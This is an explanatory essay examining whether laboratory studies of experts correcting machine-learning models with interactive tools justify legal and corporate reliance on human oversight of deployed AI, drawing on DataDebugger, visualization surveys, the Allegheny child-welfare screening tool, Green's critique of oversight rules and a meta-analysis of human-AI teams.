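# Do laboratory findings that experts can correct a model hold for the oversight of deployed AI systems?

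## Correcting a model in a study and overseeing one in use

A human-in-the-loop tool is software that lets a person inspect a machine-learning model and change its data, settings or outputs. Human oversight means assigning someone to monitor an AI system in use and to notice, correct or stop its failures. In many published studies, experts do well with human-in-the-loop tools, while legislators and companies rely on people to do well at oversight. An example of one tool makes it easier to discuss whether the studies justify that reliance.

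Xiang, Ye and colleagues, in *Interactive Correction of Mislabeled Training Data* (2019), built DataDebugger to find wrong labels in the examples a model learns from. Their harder test used 37,497 pictures of clothes from shopping websites, in 14 classes such as T-shirt, knitwear and sweater. The labels came from the sellers' descriptions, and only 61.73% were right. DataDebugger shows the pictures as dots on a map, with similar pictures close together and a colour for each label, so a patch of mixed colours suggests mislabelling. The user zooms in and confirms or corrects a few labels, and those pictures become "trusted items". An algorithm looks for the smallest changes to all the other labels that would let a model trained on them classify the trusted items correctly. The user inspects the new map, undoes the step if it went wrong, and starts another round.

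Over four rounds, one machine-learning expert checked 306 pictures and changed about a hundred labels by hand. The algorithm made some 16,000 further changes, and label accuracy rose by about 13 points to 75.02%. The expert was one of three who had met the developers every two weeks for six months to discuss what such a tool should do, and he was using the clothing data in a project of his own. When a sampling rule picked the pictures and the same expert only checked them, accuracy still reached 72.44%, so choosing the pictures through the tool's map accounted for fewer than three of the 13 points.

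*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI tool that reads head CT scans, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding. A radiologist or emergency clinician then makes a time-critical decision. This doctor is a reviewer, meaning the person assigned to check an AI system's outputs or actions, whatever their job title. Reviewers do not choose which cases to look at, so the doctor has to judge each scan as it comes, with the tool's output already on the screen. The DataDebugger expert, by contrast, worked at his own pace, looked for mistakes in data he knew was full of them, and could undo anything he did.

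Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act provides for overseers like this doctor. Providers must design what the Act calls high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal analysis of penalties under the Act, lists what those people must be able to do: understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept automated recommendations without checking them enough. These duties do not apply yet. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, an amending law moved the start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

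Automation bias is easy to observe in experiments. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians read MRI scans for a torn knee ligament, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Because this figure is a share of the errors, it doesn't show how many errors the clinicians made or whether they did better or worse with the AI than without it.

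### Three activities under one name

The phrase "human in the loop" covers very different kinds of work. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that computer scientists use it both for an annotator who repeatedly labels examples that a learning system selects because its predictions on them are least certain, and for a manager who could in theory override an algorithm's hiring recommendation. People tend to confuse three activities in particular.

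The DataDebugger expert improved a model before release. He worked on thousands of examples at a time, and what mattered was the final state of the whole collection.

The doctor's job is to check single outputs. A correction helps one patient but leaves the model unchanged, so the same error can recur. Baum and Laux call the person overseeing a system a gate if nothing takes effect until that person approves it, and a switch if the system goes ahead unless the person steps in, for example within a short veto window. When the person's attention lapses, an error goes through in both cases, because a gate approves it and a switch doesn't step in.

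Supervising an AI agent is different again because the agent plans and carries out a series of actions with tools, and a reviewer may have no finished output to approve before those actions start to have effects. Baum and Laux illustrate this with the emergency brake of an autonomous car. Nobody can correct the braking while it happens, but a person can set the sensitivity threshold in advance and revise it afterwards. They call this anticipatory oversight and suggest that it may remain workable for agents whose speed, opacity and scale prevent a person from monitoring them. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that where Article 14 applies to an agent, it still demands effective oversight, so providers must also design for limits set beforehand if watching and reacting are not effective enough.

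Work on a model continues after release, so the first boundary is not entirely sharp. Gaube and colleagues use the term systemic oversight for the work of a system designer who monitors a model's drift over many cases and eventually retrains it. They distinguish this from real-time oversight, in which someone halts, modifies or overrides a single output before it does harm. Studies of DataDebugger are fairly directly relevant to systemic oversight, but most of what people hope the doctor will do, and much of Article 14's list, is real-time oversight.

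### Internal and external validity

Internal validity, as Athey and Imbens (2016) describe it in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*, is a study's ability to estimate causal effects within the population it studied. External validity is how far the finding holds beyond the study. In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) divide external validity into four dimensions: persons, settings, treatments and outcomes. Their example changes all four. A preschool programme raised the reading scores of poor African American children in Memphis in the 1980s, and the question is whether a partly similar programme would raise the mathematics scores of poor Hispanic children in Dallas tomorrow.

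The clothing study raises the same four questions. The person was a single expert who had advised the developers, and a hired annotator might do worse. The setting was a session that the developers set up and guided. The treatment was one version of one tool. The outcome was the accuracy of training labels, which is an indirect measure of a model's accuracy and an even less direct measure of harm prevented. Internal validity is also modest, because the same man did both the interactive run and the comparison run on the same pictures, so the tool's effect can't be separated from his skill or what he remembered.

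A real effect can fail to appear in other settings. Shadish and colleagues recall the cancer drug Endostatin, which shrank tumours in Judah Folkman's Boston laboratory. Respected researchers elsewhere could not repeat the result, even with drugs shipped from Boston, until they visited his laboratory to learn how to make, store, handle and inject the drug. Folkman's team had not fully understood which conditions mattered. Developers who guide an expert through their own software may well not fully understand which conditions matter to their results either.

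Generalising is still possible. Athey and Imbens say that no design guarantees external validity, partly because people who agree to join an experiment may differ from those who do not. They recommend running studies in several settings that differ in relevant ways, and cite seven randomised experiments on microfinance whose results agreed remarkably well. With AI, the treatment also keeps changing. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a result from one model version, one narrow task and participants who know AI well may not transfer, and asks researchers to state the population, task, organisation and system for which they expect a finding to hold.

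### Counting what a reviewer catches

To measure how well a reviewer catches errors, suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and the reviewer accepts or rejects each one. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| | Output is wrong | Output is right |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer rejects it | 30 (hits) | 95 (false alarms) |
| Reviewer accepts it | 20 (misses) | 855 (correct acceptances) |
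| Total | 50 | 950 |

Sensitivity, or the detection rate, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, here 30 out of 50 (60%). Specificity is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer accepts, here 855 out of 950 (90%).

Neither sensitivity nor specificity means much on its own. A reviewer who rejects everything has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero, and is in effect doing the work without the machine. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes this trade-off, between automation bias and doing everything oneself, as a main concern of older research on automation. Overall accuracy can also mislead badly. The reviewer in the table makes the right call on 885 of the 1,000 outputs, while someone who accepts them all without looking makes the right call on 950 but catches none of the errors.

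Medical studies can be misleading here because they usually report sensitivity to disease, which is the share of sick patients whom the doctor identifies, with or without AI. This differs from sensitivity to the AI's errors, which is the share of those errors that the doctor detects. If the AI is nearly always right, a doctor who follows it blindly will have high sensitivity to disease but detect none of the AI's errors.

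False alarms also have different consequences in a study and in deployment. Xiang and colleagues ran DataDebugger's algorithm on pictures of handwritten digits after deliberately mislabeling a fifth of them. It changed 1,749 labels and got 1,389 of them right, so about one change in five left a wrong label. The changes were still worthwhile for cleaning a training set, since they raised label accuracy from 80% to 92.27%. But if one in five of a doctor's overrides were wrong, the correct ones would not help the patients affected by the wrong ones.

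### From the study to the workplace

Applying the DataDebugger findings to the doctor overseeing a deployed system requires accepting four successive claims, each of which needs support that the previous one does not provide.

1. *An expert corrected the model in a study.* This assumes that the improvement came from the person's use of the tool, and that the researchers knew the true answers. The clothing data had verified labels for comparison, so the rise to 75.02% is a solid measurement. The credit is harder to divide between the expert, the map and the algorithm. Strictly speaking, he corrected the model's training data.

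2. *The correction improved the model.* This assumes that cleaner data, or whatever else the expert changed, leads to better predictions on new cases. *Interactive Reweighting for Mitigating Label Quality Issues* (2023), which introduces a rival tool called Reweighter, supplies some evidence. Four experts used DataDebugger on the clothing data, and the resulting model's accuracy went from 71.9% to between 74.6% and 75.1%, after one to two hours of work each. (That this resembles the earlier label accuracy of 75.02% is a coincidence; the two figures measure different things.) Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A simulation-based approach for quantifying the impact of interactive label correction*, simulated annotators who never make a mistake, which gives a ceiling on what such correction could achieve. Real annotators will come in somewhere below it.

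3. *Typical users could do the same.* This assumes that they know what the experts knew. Researchers call what a tool takes for granted about its user a knowledge assumption, whether or not anyone has written it down. Xiang and colleagues say that average data annotators could use DataDebugger, but the person they tested was a machine-learning expert, and the four experts in the Reweighter study already knew both tools. Even expertise in models may not be enough. When one of those four cleaned a set of retinal scans with Reweighter, he had experience of building models for diagnosing retinal disease, and he still relied on an ophthalmologist to confirm which scans carried the wrong diagnosis.

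4. *Reviewers of deployed systems will catch their errors.* This assumes that finding bad labels in a large collection and noticing one wrong output during a shift draw on the same abilities, and that the workplace lets people use them. Gaube and colleagues make intervention depend on two things, the understanding to recognise that action is needed and the control to carry it out. An employer can easily assign the duty without providing either. All four dimensions of external validity change here at once, and no experiment with DataDebugger tests the result.

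Some of the claims could be true and others false. Someone can accept that experts improve models with these tools and still doubt every claim about the doctor. Reviewers might also do well for reasons unrelated to visualization research, such as long clinical training. The fourth claim would then be true, but the studies would still be poor evidence for it.

People tend towards one of three views on whether the laboratory evidence carries over to deployed systems. The first is that it does, because the studies show that human knowledge can repair what a model gets wrong, and a reviewer with suitable training and a good interface brings the same knowledge to a system in use. The second is that it does not, because the studies show success only in a few favourable cases. *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (Subramonyam and Hullman, 2023) bases this criticism on a survey of 52 papers in visualization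 for machine learning (VIS4ML), the research field that builds such interfaces. The third is that the evidence carries over only when the study and the workplace pose the same decision problem, with matching possible states, information, actions and scoring.

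## The view that experts' corrections carry over to deployment

People who build human-in-the-loop tools mostly imply, rather than argue, that reviewers at work will do what experts did in a study. Subramonyam and Hullman found that papers in the field present their systems as useful beyond the conditions studied, even though their conclusions come from a few machine-learning experts and well-understood data. Readers have to assemble the full case themselves. Experts know things that a model's training data leave out, so a tool that lets them use this knowledge should help wherever they work. Such tools have already helped in many published cases. Experts may even do better at work than in studies, because real work gives them more information and a stronger reason to get the answer right.

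### Knowledge that the model lacks

People can clearly have information that a model lacks, in deployment as well as in the laboratory. When a seller has labelled a sweater as a T-shirt, an algorithm that learns from sellers' labels can use only other labels, many of them also wrong, but a person can look at the picture and see a sweater. Similarly, an emergency doctor may know that the patient fell off a ladder an hour ago, which a tool that reads only the scan cannot take into account. Someone who uses extra information well will not do worse on average for having it, and will do better whenever it bears on a case that the model got wrong.

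Experts' knowledge helps only if they use it well, though. A reviewer who trusts their own knowledge too much will overturn correct outputs along with wrong ones. Human knowledge also helps more with some tasks than with others. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) defend human discretion but concede that people are less reliable at judging which students will succeed or which children are at risk than at noticing that an image classifier has called a dog a cat. Sorting clothes is much like telling dogs from cats, but hiring is closer to forecasting how someone will behave, so the clothing expert's success is weak evidence about hiring.

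### Ten years of published tools

For the claim that successes have piled up, the main source is a survey from July 2026. Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics*, went through the papers presented at IEEE VIS, the main visualization conference, from 2016 to 2025. They picked out 255 candidates by session and title, read them, and kept 184. (Their abstract gives the number as over 200.)

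They then coded each paper in 24 categories, grouped into four perspectives. The machine-learning perspective covers the kind of model, its task and its users. The visualization perspective covers what the tool displays and how, and the interaction perspective covers what it lets people do, such as adjusting a parameter or relabelling an example. The action perspective covers what users changed. In 60.3% of the papers, users made a change through the tool itself, and in another 12.5% they made it outside the tool, for instance by writing code. The remaining papers described a change only as a possibility (12.0%) or reported none (15.2%). When people used a tool to steer a model's development, they most often adjusted hyperparameters, which are training settings such as the learning rate.

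Xing and colleagues use a cost-benefit argument from information theory to explain why charts help developers build models. They treat building a model as a search in which any computer program could at first be the answer. Choosing a type of model, such as a neural network, rules out most programs, and fixing its architecture rules out many more, but each choice may also discard the best candidates. Too many remain to try one by one, so someone has to decide where to look next. Reading the raw data from each training run would take too long. An overall accuracy score is quick to read but omits most of the information a developer needs to decide what to change. A chart takes about as long to read as the score and keeps more detail, so a developer with both can choose the next step better for the same effort.

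The authors conclude that their survey provides "unequivocal evidence" of the merits of visual analytics in machine learning. The survey shows that people act on models through these tools in many ways, but none of its 24 categories covers whether the model got better. A paper in which an expert changed the learning rate to no effect would count the same as one in which accuracy rose by 13 points. The argument from information theory gives a reason to expect a benefit but doesn't measure one.

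The sample is also selective. Developers choose which case studies to present, and a tool that didn't help experts is unlikely to become a conference paper. Xing and colleagues also excluded empirical studies that did not involve a concrete system, though some of those might have tested how well people do in general. About 111 of the 184 papers report a change made through the tool, but even if every change was an improvement, that would prove only that improvement is possible. If developers had built 400 such tools and only these 111 had worked, the published record could look the same even though most of the tools had failed.

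Of the papers, 64.1% deal only with developing a model, 20.1% only with using one, and 15.8% with both. Tools for models in use have become more common since 2022, largely because of language models, whose users rewrite a prompt until they like the output. This is closer to a reviewer's job, because a person sees an unsatisfactory output and gets a better one. But that person knows what they wanted, while the difficulty for the doctor with the head scan is finding out whether there is a bleed.

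### Whether laboratories understate experts

In many experiments on AI-assisted decisions, participants read a short description of a case, cannot ask anyone for more information, and harm no one if they get it wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that people who answer calls about child abuse may treat a hypothetical call differently from a real one. Showing them wrong scores on real calls to test this would be unethical. Radiologists have done better in the clinic than in the laboratory, which gives the idea some support.

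Even if experts behave differently at work than in a laboratory, they may not do better. At work they are accountable to others, which studies have found reduces automation bias, but they are also under time pressure, which can increase it. The argument that laboratories understate experts' ability also applies much better to experiments with written cases than to studies of visualization tools. The DataDebugger expert had familiar data and no time pressure, and his conditions would probably not have been better in an ordinary workplace. If laboratories do understate experts' ability, that is a reason to study experts in the field, but it does little to strengthen the evidence from the tool studies.

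### Wrong scores on a child abuse hotline

The best-known field evidence for this view is De-Arteaga and colleagues' study of a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. It uses data from 2015 to 2017 and a statistical risk score far simpler than current AI systems. The study is especially valuable because the system made real mistakes, and the researchers could later identify which scores were wrong.

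Call workers on the hotline decide whether to "screen in" a report, which means sending a social worker to investigate the family. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Its two models use public records, including records of past contact with child welfare services and the criminal justice system. One estimates the chance that a child will later be placed outside the home, and the other estimates the chance of another report about the child. The tool converts each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest score across both models and all the children in the report. If any child scores 18 or more for placement, the tool also displays a "mandatory screen-in" flag. The worker can still decline to investigate if a supervisor approves.

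For some time, a fault made certain live database queries return zero whatever the records contained, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. The county found the fault and, unusually, disclosed it, which let De-Arteaga and colleagues compare the score workers had seen with the score the model should have produced. The two were usually the same or close. A "correct" score here is only the model's estimate from the right inputs, and the child's actual risk might still have been quite different.

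The researchers left out reports that the law requires the county to investigate, and families already under investigation, because workers had no decision to make about them. That left 11,802 reports with a score. The researchers first checked that workers had not ignored the tool. The overall share of reports investigated stayed at around 45% after the tool's introduction, but among reports whose correct score called for a flag, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

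Workers investigated 66% of the flagged reports and overrode the flag on the rest. When a flag appeared only because of the fault, they investigated 57% and overrode 43%. They were somewhat more likely to reject a wrong flag than flags in general, but they still followed most of the wrong ones.

Workers did much better when the displayed score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. The results of the investigations suggest that they chose well. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, and for 15% of the others in that range. Among reports that should have had a flag, workers investigated about the same proportion even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

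The pattern was weaker for scores that were too high. Workers were less likely to investigate an overestimated case than a correctly scored one only in the top range of displayed scores. In the lower ranges, they treated the two much alike. An overestimate can lead to an unnecessary investigation of a family, and outside the top range the workers seem to have done little to prevent this.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers succeeded because they had the caller's account, could look up the correct information in the county's records, and had done the job before there was a score. The researchers wonder whether people hired later would do as well.

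These results don't show that the workers noticed the errors. An override in this study is any decision that went against the score, so workers who judged each call on its merits and gave the score little weight would have produced much the same figures. According to the paper, workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed the inputs behind each score, which it didn't. The workers limited the damage in individual cases, but there is no sign that they recognised that the system was faulty, and the study can't be used to estimate a detection rate.

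### Later studies of the same and similar tools

Two years later, the same three researchers returned to the Allegheny data in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) and used regression to adjust for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. Workers were still more likely to investigate cases with scores that were too low, and those cases were still more likely to lead to services for the family.

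However, the fault did not affect cases at random, since the researchers could partly predict from a case's other features how far off its score would be. Cases with low scores may therefore have been more serious in ways that even the correct score missed, and a worker who simply responded to an alarming call would appear to be correcting the tool. Fogliato and colleagues say their data can show that workers did not follow the score blindly, which is a weaker claim than saying that workers spotted its errors.

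The follow-up also found that workers tended to investigate wrongly flagged cases more often than similar cases without a flag, and that those investigations were less likely to lead to services. This looks like automation bias, although there were only 41 such cases and the estimates did not reach the authors' threshold for statistical significance. It is compatible with the earlier finding, since workers may reject a wrong flag more often than a right one and still investigate some families because of it. But with so few cases, the gap between 57% and 66% is also uncertain.

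*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022) reports two attempts to measure whether workers made better decisions than the tool would have made alone. In the first, the tool alone was 4.5% more accurate than workers using it. In the second, it was 2% less accurate, and the researchers no longer drew a clear conclusion about which was better. They were more confident that workers had reduced the tool's racial disparities. Fogliato and colleagues found the same. At the same overall rate of investigation, the tool alone would have selected 66% of reports involving Black children and 51% of the others, whereas workers selected 62% and 53%.

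*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomised trial in one Colorado county, gives stronger evidence that people and scores can work well together. It followed 4,681 children from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five people decided which families to investigate, and could see a risk score for a randomly chosen subset of them. When teams could see the score, children later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. That estimate is imprecise (p = 0.068), but a combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was also 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). Access to the score did not lead teams to investigate more families overall or to concentrate on those with high scores.

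Teams that saw the highest possible score, 20, and still declined to investigate seem to have been mostly right. Without the tool, children who would have scored 20 but whom the team chose not to investigate later came to almost 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average. With the tool, the figure was 0.1, although this difference too is only marginally significant.

The trial tested the effect of adding a score to human decisions, which is less useful for judging oversight than testing the effect of adding a human to a system's decisions. The law ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided alone, so Grimon and Mills modelled one, using assumptions that favoured the algorithm. Teams with the score still did better than the modelled algorithm, but the difference was within the margin of error. The trial measured how well people and the tool performed together, but it did not examine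 faulty scores, so it does not show how many of the tool's errors people would catch.

Teams in another Colorado county made much less use of a similar score. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of meetings in Douglas County that covered 207 reports, some of them handled by teams with access to the tool. Those teams discussed the case before looking up the score. They moved on if it agreed with them, and otherwise usually gave reasons to discount it, such as that it put too much weight on a family's past or could not reflect a custody arrangement. Some of these objections were sound, because the tool had no information about the current report, but others were mistaken, as when workers assumed that it used parents' criminal records. The researchers found only two cases in which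 a high score changed the decision.

The fault in Allegheny County would probably have done little harm in Douglas County, because the teams there would have explained away the wrong scores as readily as the right ones. Explaining away scores like this protects families from a bad tool but loses most of the benefit of a good one. A low rate of following wrong scores is therefore poor evidence of oversight unless the same people do follow correct ones. The Allegheny workers meet this condition to some extent, since their decisions changed when they began using the tool.

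All three counties used closely related tools for the same kind of decision, and only Allegheny's had a known fault. Evidence from other fields is mixed. Fogliato and colleagues cite research on retail pricing and stock control in which human overrides made overall results worse, and a study in which store managers improved on an algorithm because they considered handling costs that it ignored. Like the call workers, these managers had information that the system lacked. Grimon and Mills think this may have been essential in Colorado, where the score used family history and only the team had the current allegation. A newer system that could also read the call notes might well give better scores, but it would leave workers with less independent information with which to spot bad ones.

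## The view that the evidence does not carry over

Two groups of critics doubt that experts' success with correction tools justifies relying on reviewers. Some visualization researchers have reviewed their own field's papers and found little evidence that the tools help beyond the examples shown. Some law and policy scholars doubt that people can oversee algorithms in the way many rules expect. Both groups are essentially objecting that developers and legislators assume a person with suitable information will find errors, and then treat that person's involvement as evidence that errors will be found.

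### What 52 papers on visual tools measured

In their survey of 184 papers, Xing and colleagues recorded whether users changed a model but not whether the model improved. Subramonyam and Hullman had looked for evidence of improvement three years earlier, in a smaller sample. They started with 259 papers that a previous survey had gathered for 2010 to 2020, and added 155 by searching the same conferences and journals for 2020 to 2022. They kept the 76 of these 414 papers that presented an interactive visualization for analysing a model, explained how a person could use it to change the model or its data, stated at least one design goal, and included some kind of evaluation. They then sampled 52 of the 76, because they wanted to read papers closely rather than map the whole field.

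Both researchers coded the same five papers to work out a scheme, then divided the sample between them and spent two to three hours on each paper. They noted what each tool's developers promised, which experts the developers consulted and how they tested the tool. For each "insight", meaning something a user learned from the display, the researchers recorded what the user had to know to reach it and what anybody did about it. In one paper an expert added a normalization step to an image classifier, retrained it and lowered its error by 9%, which the researchers counted as an observed action. They counted an expert's suggestion that the tool would be useful in future work as a hypothetical one. Only one person coded most of the papers, so another reader might have arrived at slightly different totals.

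| What the survey counted | Papers (of 52) |
|---|---|
| Developers consulted machine-learning experts | 26 |
| Developers consulted experts in the subject matter | 5 |
| Developers consulted both kinds of expert | 5 |
| Someone acted on an insight | 27 |
| An expert acted on an insight | 15 |
| The paper described or measured the effect on the model or its development | 19 |

In 12 of the 27 papers with an observed action, only the papers' own authors acted, in case studies they had designed. Another 15 papers described actions that somebody could take, and 10 described no action.

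Very few papers stated what a user had to know, so Subramonyam and Hullman inferred it from the design goals. In those goals, 11 papers mentioned knowledge of machine learning, 14 mentioned familiarity with the data, and eight mentioned knowledge of the subject. Many of the tools require more than one of these, but few developers talked to both kinds of expert, and in three papers the experts were the authors themselves.

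Only 19 of the 52 papers give concrete evidence that using the tool helped the model. All 52 offer a case study in which someone reasons their way to a discovery, and about two thirds add users' opinions of the tool, but only eight measure how well users performed. DataDebugger is one of the eight, so the clothing study, though it relies on a single expert, is among the better-measured work in the field.

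The 33 tools without a measured effect may still have worked, but they weaken the argument that successes have accumulated over the years, because there are far fewer measured successes than the number of papers suggests.

### Why a success might not repeat

Subramonyam and Hullman describe five threats to generalizability, meaning reasons why other people might not get the same benefit from a tool. One is vague descriptions of expertise. For example, one paper described a hypothetical user who knew little about complex modelling but was expected to interpret residuals (the gaps between a model's predictions and the true values) and parameter weights. A hospital or company that relied on this description would give the tool to the wrong people.

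Developers can also fit a tool too closely to a few examples. Many worked with well-known image datasets, such as ImageNet (nine papers), CIFAR-10 (seven) and MNIST (six), whose patterns machine-learning researchers already know well. A developer who adjusts a display until a familiar pattern appears learns that it can show that pattern, but little about what it would reveal in unfamiliar data. Most papers report one to three successful uses. Subramonyam and Hullman call this an existence proof, and point out that showing an average benefit would take many more cases and a comparison with experts working without the tool.

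The third threat is that the same few people often advised on a tool's design and later judged the result, as the clothing expert did. People who spent months asking for certain features will probably understand and like them.

The fourth threat is overgeneralizing from exploratory work. A user who suspects that some odd training pictures are confusing a model can test this by removing them and retraining. But users and developers often claim that a whole class of models learns in a certain way, and confirming such a claim requires tests on new data and new models. Some papers call their observations speculative, but most do not.

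Finally, developers rarely report how hard they had to look for a good example. A tool that makes a useful discovery every hour could lead to the same case study as one that made a single discovery in a month. This problem seems especially serious for oversight. Researchers can keep looking until they find something interesting, but the doctor with the head scan has to decide about the current patient, and a tool that helps with one scan in a hundred will be of little use.

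To reduce these problems, Subramonyam and Hullman ask researchers to report seven things:

- every dataset used in examples and tests
- limits on the size of model or data that the tool can handle
- how long users need to learn it
- where users became confused or failed
- figures for the model, its development and its deployment before and after a change
- the settings of any preprocessing steps, and how the developers arrived at them
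- how much time and effort went into finding the insights presented

The recommendations are described as tentative because their effect on research was not tested. Most of the recommended items would help readers judge whether a tool could work for another developer. Only the deployment figures would provide any information about a model in use, and they would describe the model, not the person watching it.

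### The defence of design studies

The main defence of this research is that nobody meant it to generalize. Visualization has an established method, the design study, in which researchers build a system for a real problem that a group of experts has, check with those experts that it helps, and write down lessons for other designers. Three experts and a case study are normal for such work. A designer who tries something new learns a lot from one person's success or confusion, and a large controlled trial of every prototype would waste money.

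Subramonyam and Hullman accept much of this. They say that exploratory research with a few experts is not necessarily a problem, and that it may be too early to expect tools in this field to give the same results elsewhere. But they object that authors go beyond exploratory conclusions. Papers present a case study as proof that human knowledge improves models, and later papers cite earlier ones as a "great success" when introducing the next tool. Subramonyam and Hullman quote two scholars of design research, Meyer and Dykes, who expect its authors to limit their claims to what they have learned. They think researchers need more concrete guidance on doing so.

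I find no way for a supporter of human oversight to use the design-study defence.

 

If the studies were never meant to generalize, it is not a flaw that they don't, but they also can't support a law or a company policy. They can still suggest which information a reviewer might need, which is a good reason to test an interface on reviewers but not to expect it to work.

Subramonyam and Hullman's survey left out papers about the use of models after development, so its criticism concerns people who develop models. The criticism weakens the claims that experts' corrections improve a model and that typical users could make them, but it does not directly apply to reviewers, who work with finished systems.

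### Green's case against oversight rules

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) discusses the human reviewers. Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk scores in American criminal justice and child welfare. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment when an algorithm makes a particular prediction, which is the real-time oversight expected of the doctor.

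Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. The best known is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a qualified right not to be subject to such decisions when the consequences are serious. Green objects that an agency can avoid such a rule by having someone approve whatever the algorithm produces.

Fourteen documents go further and require that staff have discretion to depart from the algorithm. Green replies that people tend to use this discretion badly. London police checking matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

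The remaining seven documents call for "meaningful" human input. None defines the term precisely, but together they suggest that reviewers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all other relevant information. Green cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust an algorithm more even when it was wrong, and others in which automation bias persisted despite both training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

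Green also gives a reason to expect these failures. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Judging an algorithm's prediction can be harder than making one's own when the algorithm is usually right and it is unclear how it reached the prediction. The clothing expert did not have this difficulty because he could see what each picture showed.

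The evidence is less uniform than Green's conclusion that people cannot reliably perform any of the desired functions suggests. Green mentions that the Allegheny call workers overrode many wrong scores, but counters with a study in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgments worse. Several of the other studies are experiments in which laypeople or law students made simulated decisions. Anyone who argues that laboratory successes don't carry over to the workplace needs a reason to think that laboratory failures do. The London police figure avoids this problem because it comes from real use. The evidence on judges is harder to interpret, because a judge who detains someone against the algorithm's advice may be considering facts that it doesn't use, and a higher detention rate doesn't show which decisions were mistaken.

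Green can answer that the two sides are making different claims. When legislators let an agency use a risky algorithm because a person will check it, they are counting on people in every office the law covers, so failures in a few settings are enough to make the rule unsafe. This is a good argument against relying on oversight everywhere, but it doesn't show that oversight never works.

Green's second criticism is that a rule requiring oversight can do harm by making a bad algorithm look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular. Judges have no reason to look at a score that may not change any sentence,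 and if it may change one, the court should have asked whether the score was good enough.

Oversight can also shift blame from the people who choose a system to the people who oversee it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, their chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detectives could have done better, but they had not chosen to buy a system that produced so many false matches. Green thinks the people who did should answer for it.

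### Proof before adoption

Green proposes that an agency justify each use of an algorithm in writing and win public approval before it begins. Green would rule out some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, however accurate they became. For the rest, the agency would consider how much individual judgment the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in testing. If the decision needs a lot of judgment and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If the decision follows fixed rules and the algorithm is trustworthy, people can leave most of the decision to it, and too much human involvement might make the results worse. In the mixed cases, people should decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

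An agency that wants people to work with an algorithm would then have to test the two together. Developers would start with laboratory experiments on laypeople, which are quick and cheap, and use the results to design experiments with the officials who would do the job. The agency could adopt the system only if these tests suggested that officials could oversee it and that their decisions improved. It would then have to monitor those decisions, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities. Green's example of public approval is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's consent to use surveillance technology since 2018.

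Most importantly, Green's proposal would have everyone assume that oversight fails until the agency shows otherwise. At present, a critic has to show that it fails, usually after someone has suffered harm.

This remedy depends on the kind of evidence the critics distrust. Officials who know they are in an experiment, with simulated cases and plenty of time, might pass Green's test and still miss errors at work. Monitoring would catch some of these failures, but only after the agency had adopted the system. A limited trial in real offices would be a better intermediate step. Grimon and Mills ran a trial of this sort in Colorado, where they showed staff a risk score for a random subset of children. Researchers could use a similar trial to study how staff handle scores that later prove wrong.

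### Whether people add anything to the AI

If people struggle to check systems that outperform them, experiments that measure the person, the system and the two together should show it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare tasks scored in different ways, it used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

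People working with AI did better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The losses came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options, such as diagnoses or categories. In tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, the average effect was positive but too uncertain to count as a gain.

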